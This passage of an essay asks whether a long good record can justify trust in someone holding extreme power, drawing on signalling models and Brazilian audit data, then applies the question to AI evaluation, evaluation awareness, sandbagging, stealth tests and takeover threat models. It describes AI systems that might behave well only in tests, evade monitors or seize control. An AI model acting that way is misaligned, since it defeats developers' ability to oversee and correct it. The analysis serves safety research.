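Most of these studies manipulated only how powerful people felt. In 66 of the 106 results that Zhu and colleagues analyzed, experimenters used methods such as asking people to recall or imagine being powerful. In 29, they gave participants a role with some authority. *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) also includes people with real positions, up to chief executives. Across its 154 papers, power correlated at .19 with behavior such as dishonesty, aggression and self-serving choices, and at .21 with behavior such as speaking up and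 innovating. Felt power accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in bold behavior that power could explain, and actual position for 11 percent.

If people change because they feel powerful, a laboratory experiment that briefly induces that feeling may be a fair model of the daily effects of high office. But a correlation of .19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in behavior. Correlations involving real positions also mix the effects of power with the traits of people who seek it. And chief executives, the most powerful people in these studies, still face constraints from boards, competitors and the police.

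### What extreme power adds

Extreme power would give its holder options that no one has had before. The volunteer has never been able to copy herself, rule for a thousand subjective years or decide the fate of everyone alive, so she has never had the chance to refuse. She made her past choices from far fewer options. Even in Study 1, where the fourth option was just a larger version of the third, adding it made leaders with one follower more likely to do harm.

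Someone with extreme power would also have no equals. She would deal only with people who depended on her and with copies of herself, who would share her blind spots. The leaders in the Swiss experiment, by contrast, were students like the people they led, and they went back to being classmates afterwards. A hospital director has an employer, colleagues at other hospitals, and friends who do not work for her.

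Some people have held parts of extreme power separately. Finance ministers affect millions of people, while slave owners had almost unlimited options in how they treated a few, with little interference from the law. Researchers could estimate the effects of numbers, options and impunity from different people and combine them if those effects simply added up. Pearl and Bareinboim note that assuming causes do not interact can justify conclusions that would otherwise be out of reach. But the assumption needs support. Bendahan and colleagues tested whether more followers and more options had a greater effect together than separately. They estimated that they did, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Their sample of 162 leaders was too small to settle the question for three followers and four options, so there is little hope of settling it for combinations that have never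 occurred.

Finally, nobody could correct the holder of extreme power. In the laboratory, the experimenters wrote the list of options, limited the losses and ended the session. Other people correct ordinary leaders all the time, which can change their minds as well as punish them. A hospital director who makes a callous decision hears about it from doctors, patients' families and perhaps the board, and may reconsider. Complaints, as well as auditors and courts, may therefore partly explain the volunteer's good record.

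## Candidates who behave well in order to be chosen

The volunteer may also have behaved well because she hoped for promotion. According to premise 6, candidates have this reason whether or not they are trustworthy. A small model shows when this incentive is strong enough to make a good record misleading.

### Waiting for a larger prize

Suppose an untrustworthy hospital director has a chance to steal from the budget. Stealing now would gain her *b* but end her hopes of promotion. If she stays honest, she may later receive great power, and abusing it would gain her *B*. She believes that promotion will come with probability *q*. Because people value later gains less than immediate ones, she also multiplies the later gain by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Waiting pays when

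δ*qB* > *b*.

If *b* = 1, *B* = 1,000, *q* = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, waiting is worth 45 and stealing is worth 1. The director does not steal, even though her chance of promotion is only one in 20, and she still would not if it were one in 800. A trustworthy director would not steal either, so their behavior does not tell them apart. Economists call this *pooling*.

Bayes' rule gives the value of a clean record. Let π be the probability that a candidate is trustworthy before the committee looks at her record, and λ the share of untrustworthy candidates who keep a clean one. If trustworthy candidates always have clean records, then

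P(trustworthy | clean record) = π / (π + (1 − π)λ).

If every untrustworthy candidate waits, λ is 1 and the answer is π, so the committee has learned nothing from the record. But some people are less patient than others. Suppose δ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among untrustworthy candidates, while *b* and *q* stay the same. The table shows the result for a committee that starts at 50 percent.

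| Size of the prize (*B*) | Untrustworthy candidates who wait | Chance that a candidate with a clean record is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 83% |
| 40 | 50% | 67% |
| 100 | 80% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 50.05% |

A clean record is strong evidence of trustworthiness when the prize is a slightly better job, but almost no evidence when the prize is enormous. Suppose a committee is 90 percent confident in a candidate and offers a prize 1,000 times as large as the temptation to misbehave. Seeing a clean record raises its confidence to only 90.2 percent. To reach 99 percent, at least 91 percent of untrustworthy candidates would have to give themselves away. In this example, that happens only if the prize is at most 22 times the temptation. Granting power in steps has the same problem if the last step is by far the largest.

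The model treats *q* as fixed, but a committee that understood the model might stop promoting people for clean records. Untrustworthy candidates would then have no reason to wait before misbehaving, so their records would become informative again and the committee would want to use them.

A clean record can count slightly against a candidate. An honest director who reports her hospital's mistakes may look worse than a dishonest one who hides them. If 95 percent of trustworthy candidates have clean records and 98 percent of untrustworthy ones do, a clean record lowers the committee's estimate that a candidate is trustworthy from 50 to 49 percent. Good people may also distort their conduct to protect their reputations. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyzes an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but fears looking biased. That fear gives her a reason to lie, and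 if she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. An honest director might similarly turn down the best supplier because a friend owns the firm.

### Five terms in office

Economists analysed such pretence in the 1980s. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from the common observation that people may act early on to acquire a reputation for being "tough" or "benevolent". *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. That person can benefit from building a reputation through useful services or accurate information, and in some situations from then exploiting it, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend for a while.

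In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) give a political example. A board must fill a post for each of five terms. One candidate is mediocre and worth 0.5 to the board per term. The other is able, and worth 1 per term if he serves the board's interests and 0 if he follows his own agenda. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is loyal. If he is disloyal, each term in the post is worth 3 to him when he follows his own agenda and 2 when he serves the board.

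For a single term, the board would choose the mediocre candidate, because a one-in-three chance of a payoff of 1 is worth less than 0.5. Over five terms, it hires the able one. He serves it faithfully for the first three terms whether he is loyal or not, so the board still puts the chance that he is loyal at one in three. In the fourth term, a disloyal man serves the board only half the time, so if the board sees good service again, its estimate rises to one in two. In the fifth term, a disloyal man follows his own agenda because he has no later term to wait for.

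The board benefits from this arrangement because it gets full value for at least three terms from a man it would never have hired had it known his motives. If his final term is bad, the board loses only the 0.5 that the mediocre candidate would have provided. But with extreme power, the final term matters more than all the earlier ones combined.

Reputation also keeps people honest only while others can respond to a betrayal. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) gives the example of Archibald Cox Jr., who broke a promise to pay high bonuses at the investment bank First Boston in the early 1990s. Key employees left for its rival Merrill Lynch, an option that people living under extreme power do not have.

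### Whom a trial catches

The waiting model describes someone who calculates, and many untrustworthy people don't. Impatient candidates take the money because they hardly value the future. Impulsive ones take it even though they would gain more by waiting. Careless ones steal small amounts and get caught.

A long clean record is good evidence against careless candidates but weak evidence against careful ones. If an untrustworthy director had a 5 percent chance each year of a slip that others noticed, only 36 percent of such directors would have a clean record after twenty years, and the committee's estimate of the chance that a director with a clean record is trustworthy would rise from 50 to 74 percent. If the chance of a noticed slip were 1 percent each year, 82 percent would have a clean record, and the estimate would rise only to 55 percent.

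People also reveal their character when they do not expect promotion. If whole brain emulation became feasible only last year, the volunteer spent nineteen of her twenty years at the hospital without any thought of being copied a million times, so those years are better evidence than the last one. But she still had ordinary reasons to behave well. Suppose that keeping her job was worth five times what she could have stolen, and that honesty gave her a 90 percent chance of keeping it. If patience varies as in the table, 78 percent of untrustworthy directors would have stayed honest for that reason alone, and a clean record would raise the committee's estimate that she is trustworthy from 50 to 56 percent. Her behavior would be most revealing if she could have gained a lot, believed nobody would find out, and expected no reward for restraint. A personnel file is unlikely to mention such an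 occasion, because nobody else would have known about it.

A trial therefore removes some kinds of untrustworthy candidate more effectively than others. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a widely used scale, has twenty items in two groups. One group covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt. The other covers impulsivity, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that people who score high on the first group and low on the second are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both.

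Suppose 100 trustworthy and 100 untrustworthy candidates go through a trial, and 60 of the untrustworthy ones are impulsive and 40 are patient. The trial exposes 54 of the impulsive candidates and none of the patient ones. The chance that a remaining candidate is trustworthy rises from 50 to 68 percent, so the trial was worth holding. But patient candidates now make up 40 of the 46 remaining untrustworthy ones, up from 40 of 100, and they are probably also better at keeping power once they have it.

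### Mayors who could not run again

To test whether politicians restrain themselves in order to be re-elected, researchers need to know what politicians do out of voters' sight. Brazil provided an unusual opportunity for such a test. A 1997 constitutional amendment let mayors run for a second consecutive term but not a third. In 2003, the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending teams of 10 to 15 auditors, who spent about a week examining how each municipality had used federal money since 2001. Mayors had not expected these audits when they spent the money.

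Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, read the audit reports for 476 municipalities and added up the money lost to rigged contracts, theft and inflated invoices. The town of Itapetinga, for example, posted calls for bids on school lunches one hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother responded in time. Of the 476 mayors, 270 were in their first term and could run again, and 206 were in their second and could not. Auditors linked 5.5 percent of the audited money to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4 percent under second-term mayors.

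Second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways too. They may be more skilled politicians, since they have won twice, or may have had more time to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore made several narrower comparisons, adjusting for characteristics of the mayors and their towns.

| Second-term mayors compared with | Extra share of audited money lost to corruption (percentage points) |
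|---|---|
| All first-term mayors, no adjustment | 1.9 |
| All first-term mayors, adjusted | 2.7 |
| First-term mayors who later won re-election | 4.0 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor before | 3.8 |
| First-term mayors, in towns with local media | 1.4 |
| First-term mayors, in towns without local media | 9.8 |

The gap remained when both groups had won re-election, when both had experience as mayor, and in most comparisons of towns where the previous mayor had narrowly won or narrowly lost. Ferraz and Finan found no clear difference between first-term and second-term mayors in violations that voters rarely notice or care about, such as accepting fewer bids than the law required for a project the town did complete. Mayors who could run again seem to have restrained themselves mainly where voters might see the results.

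This is good evidence that incentives affect conduct, but less direct evidence about character. Voters had watched second-term mayors govern for four years before re-electing them. If voters had been good at picking out honest people, these mayors should have stolen less than newcomers, but they stole more. However, the audits compare different mayors over the same period and don't follow any mayor through both terms, so they cannot show how well a mayor's conduct in the first term predicts their conduct in the second. The averages also don't show whether many second-term mayors stole a little more or a few stole much more.

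First-term mayors still lost about three-quarters as much to corruption as second-term mayors, so the prospect of a second term did not prevent most of the stealing. A plausible reason, under the waiting model, is that the reward for waiting was small compared with the temptation to steal. A second term brings roughly the same budget as the first, and only about 40 percent of mayors had won one since the amendment. Extreme power would be a far larger reward.

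Surprisingly, first-term mayors lost 3.3 percentage points more to corruption in towns with a radio station or newspaper than in towns without one, while second-term mayors lost about 5 points less. Ferraz and Finan explain this with a version of the waiting model. If voters are likely to learn what a mayor is like, a corrupt mayor gains little by pretending to be honest, so he steals as much as he can in his first term and then loses the election. The mayors who win a second term are therefore more honest on average. By this reasoning, a committee that wants a trial to reveal character should investigate its candidates so thoroughly that pretending is pointless, and accept that some of them will do harm during the trial. Brazilian towns could survive that harm, and a court could still prosecute the mayor.

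### Tests that candidates cannot game

If candidates can control their conduct, a grantor might look for something they can't control. Althaus and Baumann want manipulation-proof tests for malevolence, by which they mean very high levels of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Most current tests of these traits are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent candidate can lie in both. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries.

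Interviewing a candidate's former colleagues makes lying harder, but a malevolent candidate may have charmed, bribed or frightened them. Althaus and Baumann see more promise in recording brain activity, since a candidate might be unable to hide signs of pleasure, or a lack of distress, while watching others in pain. They compare its role to that of a security clearance, for which officials interview former spouses and neighbors and sometimes use a polygraph, despite its poor record in screening. A trusted test could also turn private suspicions into public knowledge. Many people suspected Hitler and Stalin early on, but accusations without objective evidence were easy to dismiss as slander and dangerous to make. Trust in the test would also give governments a reason to corrupt it, since they could use it to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

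Supporters of the idea have since given further reasons for optimism. Very few positions carry enormous power, so a test for them can be expensive and slow. Changes in pupil size and in the startle reflex when someone sees distressing images are cheap to record and hard to control at will. Some police forces test officers' integrity by staging temptations that the officers cannot distinguish from ordinary work. Several imperfect tests can also be powerful together if their errors are unrelated. Three tests that each catch 60 percent of malevolent candidates would together catch 94 percent. If each also flagged 10 percent of harmless candidates, the three would reject 27 percent of them, which a grantor with many applicants could accept. However, the errors may well be related, because someone who has learned to stay calm could beat all three tests.

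Measures that are hard to game also tend to be much noisier than questionnaires, so a questionnaire may predict an individual's behavior better even though some people lie on it. Being hard to fake does not make a measure informative, since height is hard to fake but does not indicate whether someone is honest.

Diagnosed psychopaths are a poor sample for developing a brain scan, because patient malevolent people usually avoid the crimes and severe problems that lead to a diagnosis. Suppose a scan catches 90 percent of impulsive malevolent people and 30 percent of patient ones. A study in prisons, where nearly all the malevolent participants are impulsive, would find that the scan catches about 90 percent of malevolent people. If the committee used it on the 46 untrustworthy candidates who remained after the imaginary trial, it would catch about 17 of them, or 38 percent. The committee could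 discover this only by learning which of the candidates who passed the scan later abused power.

A scan that nobody could fake would largely answer premise 6, because candidates could no longer produce the right result by waiting. But malevolence is only one source of abuse, and a candidate with none of the four traits could pass honestly and become corrupt ten years later.

### Whether pretence becomes habit

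Pretending is hard work, which is a good reason to value a long record when the prize is modest or uncertain. The director who waits has to hide her contempt for people she needs and pass up every chance to steal. Suppose she multiplies gains by 0.9 for each year of delay. A 5 percent chance of a prize of 1,000 in twenty years is then worth about 6 to her today. If the burden of pretending is 1 a year, twenty years of it come to about 8.8 in the same terms, so she gives up and steals. But if the prize is 10,000, waiting is worth about 61, far more than the burden of pretending. Salonen and Wiberg likewise conclude that maintaining a reputation is costly but profitable, and suggest that an attractive post could keep a revolutionary quiet for a very long time without changing his beliefs.

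That suggestion assumes that people's motives stay fixed, as they do in such models, but real people's motives might change. Aristotle thought that we become just by doing just acts, and a director who has treated patients kindly for twenty years to impress a committee may have come to care about them. Behaving well would then have helped to make her trustworthy, even though it began as a pretence.

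The Brazilian audits offer a weak test of this idea. Every second-term mayor had served a term when they could still seek re-election, and any habits of restraint they formed then did not keep them from stealing more than first-term mayors. But four years is a short time to form habits, and many of them had probably practiced little restraint. Habits may also depend on the conditions in which people form them, so a driver who has slowed down for speed cameras for twenty years may still speed where there are none.

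Even a strong effect of habit might not be enough. Suppose the committee begins 90 percent sure that the volunteer is trustworthy, and every untrustworthy candidate would have kept a clean record. Twenty years of good behavior would justify 99 percent confidence only if pretending had made nine out of ten pretenders trustworthy, and they stayed that way once they had no one to impress.

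## AI systems can be tested only where failure is survivable

An AI system's developer is usually the first to grant it power, which might be access to a company's computers, control of a research program or, one day, command of an army. Before granting any of this, the developer can test the system thoroughly, but only in conditions where misbehavior would do limited harm. The numbered argument applies to AI systems with few changes.

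| Premise | Applied to an AI system |
|---|---|
| 1. Trustworthiness shows itself only under power | How a system would treat a real chance to take control shows only when it has one. |
| 2. Validation needs outcomes | Developers would need to know how systems with known test results behaved once they had that chance. |
| 3. Outcomes are few or absent | As far as anyone knows, no AI system has yet been able to take control from humanity. |
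| 4. Past holders are a selected group | Developers release models that pass their tests, and retrain or withhold those that fail. |
| 5. Results from lesser power may not carry over | Strong systems with wide access may not behave like weak systems with little access. |
| 6. Candidates may behave well to be chosen | A system with aims of its own may behave well in tests so that developers will deploy it. |
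| 7. The first failure may be irreversible | A system that took control could prevent anyone from correcting it. |

A committee that rejects a human candidate does not change her, but a developer that finds a fault in an AI model usually trains it further until the fault stops appearing. That training may have removed the cause, or it may only have taught the model to behave better in situations like the tests. Passing the tests after such training is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness than passing them on the first attempt.

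An AI model is less certain to fake trustworthiness than an ambitious person is, because it may have no stable aims that faking would serve. But a model that never pretends could still behave badly in a situation unlike any in its training, so ruling out deception would not be enough to show that it is trustworthy.

### A test has to be safe

An *alignment evaluation* tests a system's motives. For example, developers might give the system a task that it could complete more easily by deceiving its user, and watch what it does. They have to limit the damage an untrusted system could do during the test, but the system will need some freedom to affect the world when it later does useful work. This difference is called the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. Developers can make a test more realistic in many other ways, but a test in which the system could cause a catastrophe would be as dangerous as real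 use.

A good test result is reassuring only to the extent that the system can't tell the test from real use. A system with harmful goals would not need to tell them apart reliably. Suppose it behaves well whenever it is in doubt, and real use gives it 1,000 opportunities for serious harm in a year. If it recognizes just 1 percent of them as real, it will have about ten opportunities to act on.

Measuring a system's *evaluation awareness*, its ability or tendency to recognize that it is being tested, would therefore help. But to validate such a measure, researchers would have to compare it with the system's behavior in real use before they have decided whether real use is safe. They can't solve this by disguising a second test as real use, because the disguised test has to be safe too. Some researchers look instead at a model's internal activity or written reasoning, but they would also need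 data from real use to know whether those signs mean the same thing there. Researchers who study the shift from testing to real use have proposed putting trusted human testers in the system's place, to set a rough upper limit on how well a system of about expert human ability could tell the two apart.

Developers have data from real use of the models they have already released. Those data can validate a measure for those models with the access they had, but premise 5 applies to anything beyond that.

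With a reliable measure, a developer could keep improving its tests until a system could no longer distinguish them from real use, and then train the system in them until it behaved well. This would do much to make AI systems trustworthy, so it isn't surprising that nobody has found an easy way to do it.

### Before and after

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development at the point where a system becomes able to kill everyone or to resist correction. It calls the time up to that point Before and the time beyond it After. Developers have to do all their safe testing Before, and the results have to hold After.

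They compare this to making a co-worker dictator of a country after trying him out as mock dictator of a town. The trial can show whether he abuses his mock power in front of townspeople who could beat him up and deny him the job. But it can't show whether he would order an army to intimidate parliament, because he had no army.

To get around this limit, a developer might convince a weaker system that it could take over, then train it to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would work only on a system weak enough to be fooled. The developer would still not know whether a stronger system with a real opportunity would refuse.

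A developer with a good theory of AI cognition could predict what state a system would enter when it saw a real opportunity, and then produce a similar state in the laboratory. But nobody would have tested that theory in conditions where failure was not survivable. The developer would also need a theory of how a system's mind changes as the system becomes more capable or builds its own successors.

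Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment to show how a successful theory can fail in new conditions. Aliens visit Earth before anyone has discovered Newton's mechanics, and they promise great wealth if humanity completes an interstellar delivery and destruction if it fails. Scientists then discover Newton's laws, confirm them in many ways and ask for permission to launch. The delivery would fail, because those laws break down near the speed of light. The only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator would need unusual courage to forbid the launch because of them.

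But Newton's laws were accurate enough to take people to the moon, so a theory can be reliable in places nobody has been. The step from weak to powerful AI could resemble a flight to the moon, where Newton's laws work well, or a flight near the speed of light, where they fail. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI researchers have nothing like the predictive theories that space engineers rely on. If they are right, researchers can't tell how far their present results will hold as AI becomes more powerful.

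### Five things that make the step harder

Carlsmith calls the problem of getting from safe tests to dangerous situations "generalization without room for mistakes". He lists five reasons the problem is harder with advanced AI.

Developers may misjudge the behavior they see, even in a safe test. If a system takes thousands of complicated steps in a field they don't understand, they may not know whether it did what they asked. They may then reward it for lies or shortcuts they didn't notice. Even when they recognize bad behavior, they may not be able to stop it. For example, Carlsmith points out that users can still trick models into breaking their rules, although the models can follow those rules and developers can easily check whether they did. Training a model to behave better in one situation may also cause new problems in another.

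Some tests would be safe but can't be run. Nobody can observe how a system would behave in a world where someone had cured cancer, or run thousands of trials that each take many months. Fewer tests are also safe as systems become more capable. A conversation with a poor manipulator is harmless, but people could hardly have a long conversation safely with a system that could manipulate almost anyone.

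The system may also work against its testers, which is unusual in science. A nuclear reactor, for example, can't deliberately hide its faults. Finally, developers only partly understand how their systems reach decisions, and more capable systems may reason with concepts that people can't follow.

Carlsmith thinks some of these difficulties leave less room for error than others. A system that learned to cheat on its tasks because of flawed training would not necessarily try to take over the world. It would be much worse if a system deliberately misled its developers about how it would behave in dangerous situations, because they would discover the deception only after the system had real power. He therefore wants developers to rule out deception before they rely on a system's motives. They could then learn from safe cases that resemble the dangerous step, such as the first time a system receives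 a new tool, without worrying that the system was hiding its reaction. They would still have to show that the resemblance was close enough.

### Unable or unwilling

Developers don't have to rely on a system's motives while it is too weak to do serious harm. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann et al.) distinguishes three kinds of *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. In an inability case, developers argue that the system is incapable of harmful scheming. In a control case, they argue that it is capable of scheming but that their safeguards would prevent harm. Only an alignment case relies on the system's motives, with developers arguing that it could do harm but wouldn't, because it is trustworthy.

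The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, built an inability case. They argue that a hostile system would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is basic *situational awareness*, meaning that it understands its own circumstances well enough to use them. The other is *stealth*, the ability to get around oversight as well as the most skilled people can. They chose that level because ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies.

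They wrote eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In a typical stealth test, the model had an official task and a secret one, and an automated monitor looked for signs of the secret one. To pass a situational awareness test, a model had to succeed in at least 20 percent of attempts. To pass a stealth test, it had to outperform the better half of the people who tried it. The safety case holds as long as a model passes fewer than nine situational awareness tests or fewer than four stealth tests. None of the seven models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, passed more than three situational awareness tests or two stealth tests.

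Developers can validate tests like these today because they can ask a system to use an ability and see whether it succeeds. Phuong and colleagues explicitly told the models to reason stealthily or break rules, so the researchers didn't have to guess what the models would choose to do. They also checked what was holding the models back by telling them about settings they had overlooked. Success rates rose dramatically, which suggests the models had lacked awareness of their situation rather than the skill to act on it.

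The evidence still has gaps. Some human comparison groups had only five people, and when a model failed all 50 attempts at a test, its true success rate could still have been as high as 7 percent. The researchers also took no precautions against *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model that did this would look safer than it was, so even a test of ability depends partly on whether the model performs as well as it can.

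The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause severe harm also stops holding as models become more capable. Phuong and colleagues apply their results only to the model tested and its immediate successors. Suppose a model has a quarter of the ability it would need to cause severe harm, and each generation doubles that ability. The argument then covers this model and the next, but not the third. The third model may have the same motives as the first, but its developer can no longer rely on inability and has to know what those motives are.

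Google's safety policy reflects this. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, states that the model passed three of eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, which put it below the company's threshold for concern. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published the following April, sets a level of stealth and situational awareness at which, without further safeguards, the company could no longer rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, Google considers its tendencies as well as its abilities and the company's defenses. Google can accept the risk if the defenses are good enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists AI control, which covers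 monitoring and prevention, as a separate category of defenses.

Evidence that a model is unwilling to cause harm may depend on the model being unable to undermine the assessment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that its assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that the model is unable to undermine this assessment, partly because it is not reliable enough on complex tasks. The same finding would be weaker evidence about a more reliable model, even if its goals were the same. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

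### Learning from failures that do little harm

Even if premise 7 is true, developers can learn from every failure people survive, as Carlsmith points out in another essay, *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. If they catch a system trying to gain power it shouldn't have, they can study what went wrong. Carlsmith also notes that people take irreversible risks all the time, since anyone who drinks from a bottle of water is betting that it contains no poison. Such a bet is reasonable when failure is very unlikely, so premise 7 matters most when failure is fairly likely or when nobody can estimate how likely it is.

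Small failures are good evidence that a training method doesn't work, but their disappearance is harder to interpret. Suppose a model would misbehave in 100 kinds of situation, and the developer can safely test 80 of them. The developer trains the model until it behaves well in all 80. The developer can't tell from the test results whether the training removed a common cause, in which case the other 20 problems may have gone too, or only fixed the cases one at a time, in which case all 20 remain.

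The developer can distinguish these possibilities to some extent by training the model on 60 of the 80 situations and then testing it on the other 20. If it behaves well on those 20 as well, the training probably did more than fix individual cases. But the 20 test situations are also safe. To apply the result to a dangerous situation, the developer still has to assume that it differs from the test situations no more than they differ from the training situations.

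### Taking smaller steps

Another reply is that AI systems improve gradually, so each new system need only be slightly more capable than the last one its developers understood. Whether gradual improvement is safer depends on how risk grows with the size of a step. Suppose a single large step carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If risk is proportional to size, ten steps a tenth as large carry a 2 percent risk each and about 18 percent together, so dividing the step hardly helps. If risk grows with the square of the size, each small step carries a 0.2 percent risk, and all ten together about 2 percent. The second pattern is plausible if developers can learn enough from each step to correct their course before the next, which requires time as well as small steps.

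Gradual growth in ability can also suddenly open new options. A prisoner who can jump one centimeter higher each day stays confined for months, then one day clears the wall. To predict the escape, the guards would need to know both the height of the wall and how high the prisoner can jump. Carlsmith similarly warns that developers may not know when they have reached the first system that could take over if it tried.

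Getting past that point once would not end the problem, because a more powerful successor would be a new first try. The developers could use the first system to help make the next one safe. But if the first system had behaved well only because it was waiting for a better opportunity, its help would be a further danger.

### Does "distribution shift" explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that "distribution shift" is a useful description of this problem. Real-world conditions change all the time, usually without disaster, and the danger may begin without any change in the system's surroundings. A model could become more capable within one training environment until it found an option it had previously missed. Humans likewise became dangerous to other species because of skills and goals they developed in their ancestral environment, and then used those skills to change their surroundings.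 On this view, the danger comes from how the system thinks, and the new conditions may result from that thinking.

Defenders of the term "distribution shift" reply that when a system misbehaves in use, usually either it misbehaved in training and nobody noticed, or it met a situation its training didn't cover. They add that an earlier version's good conduct gives little reason to expect the same from a later one. But if every situation outside training counts as a shift, every catastrophe involves one by definition, since the system can't have caused that catastrophe in training.

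The critics are right that the term does not explain why a system would misbehave. A developer who wants to prevent misbehavior has to study the system's goals and reasoning. Premise 5 is only that test results come from different conditions than those in which people will rely on them. This is true whatever causes the misbehavior, and it means the results cannot validate trust on their own.

### Keeping every system stoppable

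Developers could also try to avoid giving any AI system extreme power. Carlsmith thinks people should work to ensure that no single system could ever take over the world, by keeping power distributed and improving defenses as AI improves. If they succeeded, they could learn from a single system's betrayal, because others could stop it.

This becomes harder if people need some AI systems to restrain others. A group of systems might then be able to take over even though none could alone. Carlsmith distinguishes groups that would have to coordinate from groups whose members could overwhelm humanity by seeking power separately at around the same time. Preventing the systems from communicating would help against the first kind but not necessarily the second, because an event such as a war or natural disaster might give many systems an opportunity at once. If the separate attempts came months apart,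 people would have more time to deal with each one.

The number of systems is less important than how similar they are. Suppose a takeover would require five systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being willing to take part. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five are willing is one in 100,000. If the five are copies of one model, it could be close to 10 percent. A developer can reduce this risk by using different models, but models trained on similar data by similar methods may share faults. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a plan for superintelligent systems to police one another would also have to work the first time, because nobody could test it safely under the conditions that matter.

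### AI and human candidates

Developers can study an AI system in ways that the committee could never study its volunteer. They can copy the system, examine its internal workings and test it on millions of inputs, whereas the committee has 7,300 days of records from one hospital. Three million independent tests without a failure would put the failure rate in those conditions below about one in a million. (If the released system handled 100 million tasks a day, a rate at that limit would still mean 100 failures a day.)

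Developers can also return a system to the same starting state and rerun a test with a single detail changed, such as the mention of an audit. Repeating this thousands of times can show which details affect the system's behavior. The committee can't do this with the volunteer, so it will never know what the volunteer would have done on a particular day if no audit had been coming. Carlsmith hopes that researchers, with help from AI systems, could use such experiments to build a science of AI psychology that might eventually surpass our understanding of people. He notes that if AI systems deserve moral concern, these experiments should have limits, as experiments on people do.

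The committee knows what people are like. Its members can imagine how flattery would affect them, and they can read thousands of years of history about people who were flattered. They have no such experience with AI systems. A model may write like a kind person without having the attachments and fears that help keep people kind, so pleasant conversation is weaker evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere than of how a person would.

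The AI candidate also keeps changing. Google treats versions that come mainly from the same foundational training run as one model. It repeats its full assessment when a new version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. For each new version, the company has to decide how much of its earlier evidence still applies. The volunteer has also changed over twenty years, but much more slowly, and her colleagues could see the changes as they happened.

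An AI system may also become too capable for its evaluators to judge. People may be unable to check a superhuman system's research the way a hospital board can check a director's accounts. Developers could ask a slightly weaker system that they already trust to do the checking, perhaps with many copies working for a long time. Carlsmith is unsure how far this can go, since even a huge team of ordinary people might never learn to evaluate string theory research. The weaker system must also deserve the developers' trust.

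Carlsmith suspects it may not be very hard to reach the point where we would trust an AI system of roughly human ability more than a person to refuse a chance to take over the world. But he distinguishes this comparison from the question that ultimately matters, which is whether we understand the system well enough to take the risk. Nobody knows how many people would refuse such a chance, so an AI system could do better than most people and still be dangerous. A system with a 10 percent chance of abusing extreme power would be safer than a person with a 50 percent chance, but someone who needs to be 99 percent sure that the power won't be abused should give it to neither.

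## What AI tests have shown about behaviour outside the test

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0 percent, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same case, attributes the drop to the model having become far better at noticing tests. To see how the model behaved when it didn't recognize a test, Anthropic's researchers adjusted its internal activity to suppress this recognition during an audit before release.

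Developers now have better measurements of how often models recognize tests. They have also seen several models do real damage in conditions nobody meant to create.

### How often models recognize a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. This misses any recognition that the model does not write down, and it probably misses more in newer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

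Anthropic therefore also looks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit with interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means the internal evidence links the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the system card for Mythos 5.2, the report Anthropic published with the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

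These figures may undercount how often models recognize tests, because a transcript scores below 6 if the model noticed the test but acted no differently. They also don't measure whether the affected choices became better or worse, and cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about this. The audit overstates Mythos 5.2's safety if recognizing the test made the model more careful, and understates it if the model became careless because nothing seemed to be at stake.

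### Whether recognition changes behavior

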